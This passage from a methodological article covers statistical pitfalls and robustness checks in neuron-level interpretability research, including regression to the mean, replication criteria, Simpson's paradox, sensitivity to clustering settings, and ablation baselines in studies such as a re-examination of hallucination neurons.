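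van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that results selected for being statistically significant overstate the true effect on average, and that the relative overstatement grows as statistical power falls. In the example, suppose the true rise is 0.2. With a standard error of 0.2, only 17% of token sets would give a significant result at the 5% level, and by their formula the rises on those sets would average about 0.5 in size. A true rise of 0.2 could therefore easily have led to both tables.

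They also show how much to shrink the first estimate. If true effects in comparable analyses follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and an analysis gives an estimate $b$ with standard error $s$, the expected true effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[\beta \mid b] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,b$$

With $\tau = 0.2$ and $s = 0.2$, the fraction is one half, so the best guess after set A would have been 0.25, not 0.5. Choosing $\tau$ is difficult because nobody has a catalogue of trends across neuron clusters to estimate it from.

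Researchers often look for a cause of such a drop, for example in the topics of set B. Shiffrin and colleagues recall how the Victorian scientist Francis Galton dealt with a similar puzzle about height. Tall adult children tended to have shorter parents, which might suggest that diets had improved, but tall parents also tended to have shorter children. A researcher with many trends can run the same check by picking the largest ones on set B and looking them up on set A. If those trends shrink about as much, there is no reason to blame set B's text.

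Large drops in effect size are common in other fields. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated tests of 274 published claims. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the repeats. The team expected some decline because it had repeated only positive results. But this selection may not explain all of the decline. After allowing for selection, *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment* (2019) estimated that 10 of 46 effects had fallen by at least a quarter.

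### Estimating the difference between the tables

On set A, the rise of 0.5 is 2.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.012). On set B, the rise of 0.2 is one standard error from zero (p = 0.32). This difference in significance does not establish that the trend was present on set A and absent on set B. The statistician Andrew Gelman warned against that inference in a 2005 blog post, *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, and again in a 2006 paper with Hal Stern. Their example has the same proportions, with estimates of 25 and 10 and a standard error of 10 for each.

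The remedy is to estimate the difference itself. For independent token sets, its 95% interval is

$$(0.5-0.2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2} = 0.30 \pm 0.55$$

The interval runs from −0.25 to 0.85, so the data are consistent with a large drop, no drop or a small increase. A p-value of 0.005, which most researchers consider very strong evidence, can easily be followed by one of 0.2 in a repeat experiment. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), another post on Gelman's blog, points out that in two identical experiments, estimates with these p-values differ by only 1.1 times the standard error of their difference, about the same as in this example.

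Researchers often compare the conclusions of two separate tests instead of testing the difference directly. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers who needed to test whether a treatment affected the sexes differently did so only 29% of the time. Most of the others compared the separate conclusions for each sex. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of treating two significant results as equal, when the results can differ greatly in size.

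Requiring significance on both sets is a poor test of a real trend because the expected agreement depends on the power of both studies, as Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*. If the true rise were 0.5, each set would give a significant result about 70% of the time, and both would do so only about half the time.

A more lenient test uses a prediction interval, the range in which a second estimate should fall if the true value is the same. Set A gives a range of $0.5 \pm 0.55$, or −0.05 to 1.05. Set B's rise of 0.2 falls inside it, but a rise of zero would too. *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science* (2015) found 72 of 92 repeated effects inside or above such intervals, including some that had changed sign. An estimate inside a wide interval shows little more than that the original study was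 imprecise.

Hedges and Schauer (2019), in *More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication*, calculated how little power a comparison of two studies has. If the original study had an 80% chance of detecting its effect, and the effect is absent in a second study of the same size, a test of the difference between them will detect it only 51% of the time. If the effect has halved instead, the chance is at most 29%, even with an unlimited second sample, because the first study's sampling error remains. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a vanished effect with two studies of equal size, the original study would need 98% power.

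This limit matters less for language models, because text is easy to obtain and the second estimate can be made precise enough to interpret by itself. With sixteen times as many documents in set B, the standard error of the rise would fall from 0.2 to 0.05. An estimate of 0.2 would then have an interval from 0.10 to 0.30, which excludes both zero and the original 0.5. The researcher could report a real but much smaller rise without working out how far off the estimate from set A was.

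Researchers need to choose the criterion for success in advance, because the same tables can meet one criterion and fail another. The rise is not significant on set B alone, but set B's 95% interval, −0.19 to 0.59, includes the original estimate. The average of both rises, 0.35, is significant (p = 0.013), although it carries over set A's bias. When Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria to their repeats, the success rate ranged from 29%, when the repeat's interval had to include the original effect, to 75%, when they analyzed both studies together.

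### How much a repeat is worth

A second table that repeats the predicted order of clusters supports the claimed trend more strongly when that order is less likely to occur by chance. If the clusters don't truly differ, three will fall in the predicted order one time in six, and five will do so one time in 120.

Let $p$ be the probability that the trend is real, judged after the first table. Let $r$ be the chance that the second table shows the predicted order if the trend is real, and $c$ the chance that it does so if the trend is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a successful repeat is

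$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{order returns}) = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,c}$$

If the repeat fails, $1-r$ and $1-c$ replace $r$ and $c$. Suppose $p$ is 0.20, a sceptical but not dismissive starting point for a trend noticed during exploration.

| Second table | Chance of this result if the trend is real | Chance if it is false | Probability that the trend is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order returns, three clusters | 0.8 | 1/6 | 0.55 |
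| Order returns, five clusters | 0.8 | 1/120 | 0.96 |
| Order returns, three clusters, shared tokens | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Order fails, three clusters | 0.2 | 5/6 | 0.06 |
| Order fails, three clusters, real trend shows only half the time | 0.5 | 5/6 | 0.13 |

With three clusters, a successful repeat makes an unlikely claim slightly more likely than not. With five, it raises the probability much more, because a false trend would rarely produce the full order. A real trend may also be less likely to repeat in full across five clusters, but this has a smaller effect. Even if it did so only 40% of the time, a successful repeat would still raise the probability to 0.92.

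Sharing tokens with set A removes most of the benefit of a second table, because the second table then repeats set A's errors. If the whole rise in the example were noise, a second table that shared roughly 55% of its documents with set A would still show the same order about 60% of the time.

The chance that a second table shows a real trend depends on the true values and the number of documents. A set the size of B would show the full order about 78% of the time if the true values were those in set A's table, close to the assumed 0.8, but only 41% of the time if they were those in set B's table. In the second case, a successful repeat would raise the probability that the trend is real to only 0.38. With sixteen times as many documents, the 41% would rise to 84%.

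These calculations use only the order and ignore the size of the rise, which is less favourable to the claim here. Set B's rise of 0.2 is closer to zero than to 0.5. If errors are normally distributed, it is about half as likely under a true rise of 0.5 as under no rise. Judged by size alone, the repeat would therefore lower the probability of a rise as large as the original from 0.20 to about 0.12. The result is 1.6 times as likely under the shrunken estimate of 0.25 as under no rise, which raises the probability of a rise of that size from 0.20 to 0.29. The second table therefore modestly supports a small rise and counts against the larger one that the researcher first reported.

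So far, we have assumed that a false trend arises by chance. If rare words throughout the source tend to come from medical documents, a response to medicine will also reproduce the order in the second table, no matter how many clusters there are.

### When the trend does not return

Suppose set B had given 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15, so that the deep cluster responded slightly less than the shallow one. The trend may have been noise, set B may have been too small, or the trend may hold only for some kinds of text.

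The new estimate of the rise is −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to 0.34. This excludes the original 0.5, but not the 0.25 that the researcher should have expected after allowing for regression to the mean. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.25, the researcher would need a standard error of about 0.09, which would take about five times as many documents. Further samples can distinguish between the explanations.

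| Explanation | Much larger fresh sample from set A's source | Large samples from several other sources |
|---|---|---|
| The trend was noise | Rise close to zero | Rise close to zero in all of them |
| Set B was too small | Rise returns | Not needed to decide |
| The trend holds only for some text | Rise returns if the source contains enough of that text | Rises differ by more than sampling error |

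The explanations can also overlap. If set A happened to contain too many medical abstracts, its rise reflects a real response to medical text but misrepresents the whole source because of sampling error. A large fresh sample with the usual mix of topics might show almost no rise. To find the cause, the researcher would need to examine medical and other documents separately and compare the results.

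If sets A and B come from different sources and the rise in A does not repeat in B, the most useful next step is to draw a fresh sample from A's source. If the rise is missing there too, the failure can be explained without the difference between sources. But the rise may also be real and limited to A's source. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a reason to take that possibility seriously, since the word-frequency trends they found in one source for BERT seldom appeared in all four.

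Even a clear difference between two sources is little evidence about text in general. Hedges and Schauer distinguish whether the studies at hand agree from how much results vary in a wider population of studies. Two sources can be enough to settle the first question, but they give only one difference for estimating the variation. Suppose the true rises in two sources are 0.5 and 0.2, with negligible sampling error. Their standard deviation is 0.21, but if rises across sources follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.09 to 6.8. With ten sources and the same observed standard deviation, it would run from 0.15 to 0.39.

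The choice of sources matters as well as their number. Li and colleagues studied forecasts of psychology experiments that many laboratories repeat, and recommend deliberately varying characteristics that might affect the result. If every site follows an identical protocol, the data can't show which conditions matter. Ten collections of news articles would therefore be a poor choice for studying neurons. Sources that differ in medical content, formality and document length could show which of these the rise depends on.

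Li and colleagues also distinguish the confidence interval for an average effect from the prediction interval for a new study. If ten sources had an average rise of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.21, the confidence interval for the average would run from 0.05 to 0.35, while the prediction interval for another source of the same size would run from −0.30 to 0.70. The average rise would be clearly positive, but the next source could well show a fall.

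### Averages that hide opposite trends

Examples within one token set can disagree in the same way. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a 2024 forum post, describes how this disagreement misleads researchers who change part of a model and measure the average effect on its output. If the change has an effect on one set of prompts and none on another, the average across both sets is still positive, and the hypothesis appears to hold for all the prompts.

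The post's author had run into this twice. In one case, a learned feature seemed important for identifying who receives something in a sentence, but it mattered only in prompts where the giver's name came before the recipient's in the opening clause. The author still thought the wider explanation of the model's behaviour was probably sound, but had not tested it rigorously.

The other case involved steering vectors, lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. On questions about gun rights, the average response rose smoothly as the vector became stronger, but responses to a substantial fraction of the questions moved the opposite way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured this on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). For each question, they fitted a line showing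 how the model's preference for the target answer over the alternative changed with the vector's strength. In several datasets, the line sloped the wrong way for almost half the questions.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The vector worked better when the target answer was, for example, option B instead of option A, although the researchers had balanced the options when they built the vector. This explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Each vector is an average of differences between pairs of activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) found across 36 such datasets that steering was less reliable when those differences pointed in dissimilar directions, so their spread can be used to predict where steering will be unreliable.

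A repeat on new tokens does not reveal that a trend reverses in some documents. If the response to rare words rises by 0.6 across the clusters in 60% of documents and falls by 0.4 in the other 40%, the average rise is 0.2. Any large sample with the same mix will give 0.2 again, so both tables will support the claim that the response rises, even though it falls in 40% of documents.

The post's author recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean. For a trend across clusters, the researcher can calculate the rise for each document, but noise alone will make some of these values negative. If every document had a true rise of 0.2, measured with a standard error of 0.4, about 31% would still show a fall. Splitting each document's tokens into halves helps separate noise from real differences, because a document with a real fall should tend to show it in both halves. The author also warns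 that testing one explanation after another, or removing examples until the variance is low, starts to look like p-hacking. It is safer to choose the groups of documents on set A and compare them on set B.

Pooling groups can even reverse a trend that holds in each of them, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Shiffrin and colleagues give an example from Canada in the 1970s. French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking ones both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97), but fewer in the country as a whole (1.85 against 1.95). The trend reversed because most French-speaking families lived in Quebec, where families were smaller.

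The same can happen to the invented neurons. Suppose the shallow cluster's response to rare words is 0.1 and the deep cluster's is −0.1, both within medical text and within other text. As before, medical context raises activation by 0.5 in the shallow cluster and 3.0 in the deep one, and medical text makes up 25% of the rare words but 5% of the common ones. That 20-percentage-point difference adds 0.1 to the shallow cluster's response and 0.6 to the deep cluster's, so the pooled table shows 0.2 and 0.5. The pooled response rises with depth, although the response falls with depth in both kinds of text. A fresh sample with the same mix would show the same false rise.

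## Checks beyond the choice of tokens

Repeating the clustering on a second token set changes only the text. A trend that reappears on new tokens may still depend on the linkage rule, a cut-off or the particular trained model, and the neurons involved may have no effect on the model's predictions. Researchers test these possibilities by changing one thing at a time and keeping the tokens the same.

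### Linkage, thresholds and statistics

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much each choice in an analysis can matter. The researchers looked for neurons that behave differently on particular languages, using 100,000 Wikipedia tokens in each of seven languages. If $p_k(v)$ is the distribution of a neuron's activations $v$ on language $k$, the overlap between languages $k$ and $l$ is

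$$S_{kl} = \int \min\bigl(p_k(v),\, p_l(v)\bigr)\,dv$$

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values. For each neuron, single-linkage clustering divides the seven languages into two clusters. The neuron counts as a language neuron if no two languages from different clusters overlap by more than a threshold. It counts as a single-language neuron if the smaller cluster contains one language. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method found 2,972 single-language neurons. The team then changed one setting at a time and compared each new selection with the original.

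| Setting | Changed to | Neurons selected | Jaccard index with the original set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linkage | Average | 2,939 | 0.99 |
| Linkage | Complete | 2,848 | 0.96 |
| Statistic | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 2,970 | 0.99 |
| Statistic | Jensen-Shannon | 2,999 | 0.95 |
| Statistic | Squared Hellinger | 3,066 | 0.92 |
| Statistic | Energy distance | 4,797 | 0.58 |
| Statistic | Wasserstein distance | 5,603 | 0.47 |
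| Histogram bins (originally 400) | 50 | 2,983 | 0.996 |
| Histogram bins (originally 400) | 10 | 3,116 | 0.92 |

The choice of statistic can affect the results, but the linkage rule hardly does here. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten leaves the overlap unchanged but makes the Wasserstein distance ten times as large. The energy distance also grows with scale, so both distances favour neurons with large activations.

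The two lowest indices partly reflect the size of the sets. A set of 5,603 neurons and one of 2,972 cannot have an index above 0.53. Their index of 0.47 means they share about 2,740 neurons, so the Wasserstein set contains 92% of the original set. However, when the team replaced the activations of only the top 2,972 neurons in the Wasserstein ranking, the model's prediction error on the target language rose by 0.62, compared with 1.20 for the original set. The two statistics therefore select many of the same neurons but rank them very differently. When a new setting changes the number of selected neurons, researchers should also compare sets of equal size.

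The method always divides the languages into two clusters. To test this choice, the team checked whether the larger cluster could be split again at the same threshold. It could be for only 50 of the 3,626 selected neurons, so two clusters were usually enough.

Changing where activations are measured had a larger effect. Llama-3.1-8B multiplies each neuron's activation by a second signal before passing it on. The researchers selected neurons using this product instead of the activation. They then replaced the neurons' activations and measured selectivity, which is the damage to the target language divided by the damage to other languages. Across two models, selectivity fell by 29 to 37% for the overlap method and by 74 to 90% for two methods that compare firing rates. The product is positive on about half the tokens in every language, so a firing rate with a threshold of zero no longer distinguishes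 the languages.

These comparisons all use the same Wikipedia tokens to select neurons. They show how much the settings matter on that sample, but not whether a new sample would give the same neurons.

Thresholds can also produce groups from random data. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the values a model expresses unprompted with those it expresses when told to. They found a direction in the model's activations for each kind, and the two directions define a plane. They took the neurons whose output weights lie most strongly in this plane and picked those within 30 degrees of one of three axes. One axis represents what the two kinds share. The other two are at right angles to it, point in opposite directions, and represent what is unique to each kind.

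The paper treats the presence of all three groups as a sign that the two mechanisms partly overlap and partly differ. But each group covers 60 of the plane's 360 degrees, so one in six neurons with random output weights would fall into each. The share would be one in nine with a cut-off of 20 degrees, and one in four with 45 degrees. A group is informative only if it contains more neurons than chance predicts, preferably over a range of cut-offs. The paper's steering experiments are better evidence, because shifting the model's activations along the two directions changes the values it expresses.

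Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, propose a single number for how much a result $M$ depends on the settings:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\max M - \min M}{\operatorname{mean} M}$$

Suppose the rise across the invented neurons' clusters is 0.5 with three clusters, 0.4 with four and 0.6 with five. The sensitivity is then 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Trying more settings can only widen the range. The ratio also becomes meaningless if the mean is close to zero, as it will be when the trend changes direction between settings. Reporting the result for every setting is safer.

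### Rankings that disagree

Before clustering, researchers often rank neurons and keep the top ones, as in the work on rare-token neurons. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared three ways to rank the 768 positions in multilingual BERT's representation of a word by their relevance to a grammatical attribute, such as tense or number. One uses the weights of a linear classifier. Another assumes normally distributed activations and repeatedly adds the most informative position. The third compares average activations, for example between singular and plural words.

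The researchers tested 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In every combination, the three top-100 lists shared more positions than the 1.7 expected by chance, but they also differed. When positions were ranked by average activations, the top-100 lists for number in Spanish and in French shared 70 positions, against 13 expected by chance. The method that assumes normal distributions rarely produced lists this consistent between languages. Whether a model seems to use the same neurons for both languages therefore depends partly on the ranking method.

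Researchers usually judge a ranking of neurons by training a classifier on the top neurons and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov found that this accuracy reflects the quality of both the ranking and the classifier. In some cases, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its best ranking. A fair comparison therefore uses the same classifier for every ranking.

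They also changed the activations of highly ranked neurons to see which ones the model used. Changing the neurons with the largest differences in average activation affected the predictions most, although ranking neurons by that difference did not do best in the classifier tests. A neuron can contain information about tense without the model using that neuron to choose a tense.

### Other training seeds, sizes and families

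"Seed" can refer to the random start of a clustering run or to the random initial weights of a model. Trying another clustering seed is usually quick, but trying another model seed requires a separately trained copy of the model. Comparing copies shows whether a finding is specific to one training run or holds more generally for that kind of model.

Neurons have no common numbering across copies, so neuron 8 in one copy has no special relation to neuron 8 in another. In their 2024 study, Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons by their activations instead, using five copies of GPT-2 and 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. The best of thousands of candidates will look similar by chance, so they subtracted the highest correlation with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer:

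$$u_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron in copy $m$, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with a random mixture. The team called a neuron universal if $u_i$ was above 0.5, but noted that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The other neurons could still carry information that all copies learn, because each copy may spread it over its neurons differently.

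Because so few neurons have a match in another copy of the model, researchers can rarely check whether a cluster has the same members there. They can still cluster the second copy separately and check whether the trend reappears. Trends across layers may be more likely to reappear than most, because a neuron's best match tended to lie at a similar depth.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* extends the comparison to language models from four families, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. It counts a pair of neurons as shared if each is the other's best match, without requiring a minimum correlation, so its counts are not comparable with those of Gurnee's team. The number of shared neurons follows a power law in the total number of neurons $x$:

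$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad 0.5 \lesssim \alpha \lesssim 0.7$$

The total number of neurons grows about fiftyfold from the smallest models to the largest, from 40,000 to 2 million. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the number of shared neurons would grow about tenfold, so their share of the total would fall to about a fifth of what it is in the smallest models.

The shared neurons also become more selective in larger models. The researchers compared each neuron's output weights with the directions that represent individual tokens. The excess kurtosis of the resulting scores is high if the neuron strongly affects only a few tokens. The average excess kurtosis rose with model size for the shared neurons but stayed near zero for the others. In larger Pythia models, the shared neurons' strongest activations also fell more often on code and mathematics. The Pythia models all trained on the same data, so differences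 in training data don't explain this shift. A cluster analysis of a small model may therefore miss groups that exist in a larger one.

One experiment combined matching across models with new text. The researchers took two neurons that were active on JavaScript in The Pile, one with a match in another model family and one without. They used each neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of code in several languages. The matched neuron had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means selecting all the JavaScript and nothing else. The unmatched neuron scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from random selection. This suggests that a match in another model could help predict which descriptions of neurons will generalise, although the experiment compared only one neuron of each kind.

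### What should carry over to another model

Researchers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise across models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that it is unclear what would count as a representative sample of language models. Released models reflect particular research or commercial interests, so they are not a random sample of possible models. Trott proposes five ways in which a mechanism could be the same in two models. The table applies them to the invented neurons.

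| Respect | Possible claim about a second model |
|---|---|
| Function | Some group of neurons responds more to rare words |
| Position | The response rises from shallow to deep layers |
| Development | The rise appears at the same point in training |
| Relation | The deep cluster depends on the output of the middle one |
| Configuration | The clusters' weights lie in similar regions |

To test some of these, Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models. In all four sizes, such heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, but their position varied. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between copies of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low and end high will be highly correlated,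 so the similar timing is better evidence than these correlations, though it may not extend from attention heads to neurons.

Trott accepts that researchers who only want to understand one important model don't need to generalise, but argues that most interpretability researchers want to make wider claims. Even if automated tools could analyse each new model directly, Trott argues, researchers would still need a way to describe how the results resemble each other. The case for analysing each model directly has some force for neuron clustering, because repeating the analysis on another model is often easier than arguing about whether the result would hold there. But the researcher still has to decide what counts as a repeat. If a second model also has a group of neurons that respond to rare words, but in its middle layers rather than the layers where the first model had them, the claim about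 function holds but the claim about depth fails.

A third objection is that two mechanisms are the same if they do the same thing, so comparing them in the other respects is unnecessary. Trott agrees that having the same function is the minimum requirement, but thinks agreement in other respects makes the match more convincing.

### Switching neurons off

Activation patterns do not show whether a model uses the neurons in a cluster, so researchers test this by replacing the neurons' activations and measuring how much the predictions change. For the invented neurons, the researcher could replace the deep cluster's activations whenever the model reads a rare word and check whether its prediction of the next token gets worse. The researcher would then do the same with four random neurons from the same layers for comparison.

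The measured effect of replacing neurons' activations can depend on the replacement value. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* identified 188 neurons specific to English in Llama-3.1-8B. Setting them to zero raised the prediction error on English by only 0.011, while replacing their activations with the average from the other six languages raised it by 1.466. Most of these neurons already have averages near zero on English text, so setting them to zero changes little, and a researcher who tried only zero would have concluded that they hardly matter.

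Moving activations far from their usual values might do damage whichever neurons are involved. To test this, the team shifted the activations of random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. Averaged over the seven languages, this raised the error on the target language by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, so the size of the shift does not explain the result. Shifting the random neurons also damaged the other languages just as much as the target language.

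Random neurons are still an easy comparison, because many neurons have little influence on anything, as Liu's team found in Pythia-410M. Any selection that favours influential neurons will beat a random set, even if the description of what the selected neurons do is wrong. A harder test compares the cluster with equally influential or equally active neurons from outside it.

### Neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B

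Shilov and colleagues used causal tests on about ten million prompts. For each prompt, they scored neurons by multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the activation would affect the prediction. They kept the top five neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, and divided the resulting network into communities.

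They then tested the communities on new prompts. To measure how far a change moves the model's prediction from $p$ to $q$, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the prediction stays the same:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

A community has to pass three tests on a prompt in the same set of layers:

- **Necessity:** setting the community's neurons to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
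- **Sufficiency:** setting the other feed-forward neurons in those layers to zero gives a divergence of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** setting the community and the other neurons to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7.

The last test is needed because any community would be sufficient in layers that do not matter for the prompt. The sufficiency and layer tests leave a few neurons untouched because those neurons are important on many prompts.

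Communities of at most 128 neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts. A single community passed in at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts, and in at least twelve on 3.3%. Passing means the community accounts for what the feed-forward neurons in those layers contribute, not for the whole prediction.

With thousands of communities, some will pass by chance. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the team shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. The shuffled communities passed on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Shuffling is a stricter baseline than choosing random neurons, because the shuffled communities still consist of influential neurons.

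In the same experiment, the team also scored neurons without the gradient. The resulting communities passed the test on only 2.5 to 2.7% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled communities did. Clustering by activation alone may therefore group neurons that are highly active together but have little joint effect on the prediction. However, the experiment used only the five highest-scoring neurons per layer, so clustering based on full activation patterns might do better.

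Coverage also depended on the resolution, which determines how finely the method divides the network. The best single resolution covered 5.7% of prompts, and pooling six resolutions raised this to 10.3%. Almost half the prompts in the pooled total were therefore covered only by communities found at the other resolutions.

One community consists of six neurons in six layers and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". On prompts ending in "an", removing these neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the widely important neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053. But removing any one of the six made almost no difference, because the others compensated. Testing them one at a time would have suggested that none mattered. Other communities have less redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron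 raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Redundancy also affects how to interpret agreement scores. If re-clustering on new tokens drops one of the six neurons, the Jaccard index falls to 0.83, even though the remaining five can perform the same function.

Shilov's team also measured coverage on the prompts used to build the communities. It was 10.2%, almost the same as the 10.3% on new prompts from the same sources, so the carried-over communities worked equally well on new text. But the team found that the communities depended on the data used to build the network, so re-clustering on other prompts could produce different communities even though the original ones still work.

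### Hallucination neurons re-examined

*H-Neurons* (2025) reported that a tiny fraction of a model's neurons can predict and influence hallucinations, or false answers. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* tests this claim with a five-step protocol on two models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version MedGemma 4B, and three question sets: TriviaQA for general knowledge, BioASQ for biomedicine and NQ-Open for questions from web users.

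The researchers took 2,000 questions from each set and generated ten answers to each. They kept only the questions whose ten answers were all right or all wrong. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these two groups by how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output. An L1 penalty set most of the classifier's weights to exactly zero, and the researchers counted the neurons with non-zero weights as hallucination neurons. This left between two and nine of the 348,160 neurons, depending on the model and question set.

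These few neurons were often enough to detect hallucinations. The researchers measured this by AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other. Guessing gives 0.5. For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. For MedGemma, it was 0.735, 0.955 and 0.612 on the same datasets.

The protocol then tests whether other neurons could have done this too. The table gives the results for Gemma. The TriviaQA figures come from a separate run that selected ten neurons.

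| Step | Cause for concern | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones (above 0.7 or below −0.7) | More than about 30% of selected neurons have one | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Repeat the selection on five bootstrap samples | Mean Jaccard index below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Rank neurons with an L2 penalty instead | Less than 50% of selected neurons rank equally high | 10% | 25% | 0% |

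The remaining steps are to switch the neurons off and to repeat the selection with other question sets and models.

The low scores in the second and third rows probably have the same cause. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and their weights must sum to 1. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute weights, so it equals 1 however the weight is divided. Which neuron the classifier selects then depends on small differences between samples. An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights, so it equals 1 if one neuron has all the weight but only 0.5 if they share it equally. The L2 penalty therefore spreads the weight over both neurons, and neither stands out.

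A mean Jaccard index of 0.47 means that two selections of equal size share about 64% of their neurons. BioASQ misses the protocol's threshold by only 0.01, and five bootstrap samples are few for judging such a small difference. All three sets would fall short of the 0.8 threshold proposed for circuits. The authors describe their own thresholds as empirical guidelines, not principled limits.

The causal evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. For Gemma on TriviaQA, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 0.496 to 0.472. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 0.482, which is more than half as large a drop. For MedGemma on BioASQ, accuracy fell from 0.486 to 0.477 with the selected neurons switched off but rose to 0.504 with random ones switched off. The paper's p-values (<0.001 and 0.026) compare switching off the selected neurons with leaving the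 model unchanged, so they don't test whether the selected neurons matter more than random ones.

The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because switching the neurons off should have raised accuracy if they caused hallucinations. One possible reason is that the classifier also kept neurons that predict correct answers. The authors acknowledge that switching the neurons off may have made the model worse in general.

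Gemma's selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Four is far more than random selection from 348,160 neurons would give, but almost any regularity in the data would produce more overlap than chance. The selections for Gemma on TriviaQA and MedGemma on BioASQ shared three neurons.

The classifiers did better on new question sets than this overlap suggests. The one trained on NQ-Open scored 0.809 on BioASQ, although no neuron was selected for both sets. Different neurons can therefore carry much of the same information.

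For this reason, the authors say their results refine the original claim rather than refute it. Small sets of neurons do detect hallucinations, but the method does not find a unique set responsible for them. The authors also consider the causal effect confirmed. The evidence supports their conclusion about detection but leaves the causal claim uncertain.

Clustering could help with this kind of instability. If a researcher first groups highly correlated neurons and then compares the selected groups, replacing one neuron with a close substitute no longer counts as disagreement.

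### Which checks are common, and where to start

No one seems to have counted how often researchers run each check, but recent papers give some indication. Many researchers switch off the selected neurons and compare the effect with switching off random ones. Testing several models is also common, and Han and colleagues used seven. Researchers compare different settings less consistently and often report these comparisons in appendices. Few select neurons again on resampled data or use several training seeds.

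Complete protocols are still mostly proposals. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* offers its five steps as a minimum standard, but applies the first three only to Gemma. It also proposes, but leaves for later work, a harder causal test using neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. Barez and colleagues propose repeating each analysis with several random seeds, other settings and reworded inputs, and testing necessity and sufficiency against an equal number of random components. They acknowledge that thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that the full set of tests could be too expensive for large studies.

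A small team could start with the checks that cost least and are most likely to expose a problem early.

| Order | Check | Extra work | Current use for neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other starting points for the clustering | Re-run on recorded activations | Routine |
| 2 | Other numbers of clusters, linkage rules, cut-offs and statistics | Re-run on recorded activations | Some papers |
| 3 | Resampled documents from set A | Re-run on recorded activations | Rare |
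| 4 | Fresh tokens from the same source | Record activations on new text | Rare |
| 5 | Switching clusters off, compared with matched neurons | Many runs of the model | Common with random neurons, rare with harder controls |
| 6 | Tokens from another source | Record activations on new text | Some papers |
| 7 | Other training seeds | Repeat the analysis for each copy | Rare |
| 8 | Other model sizes and families | Repeat the analysis for each model | Common |

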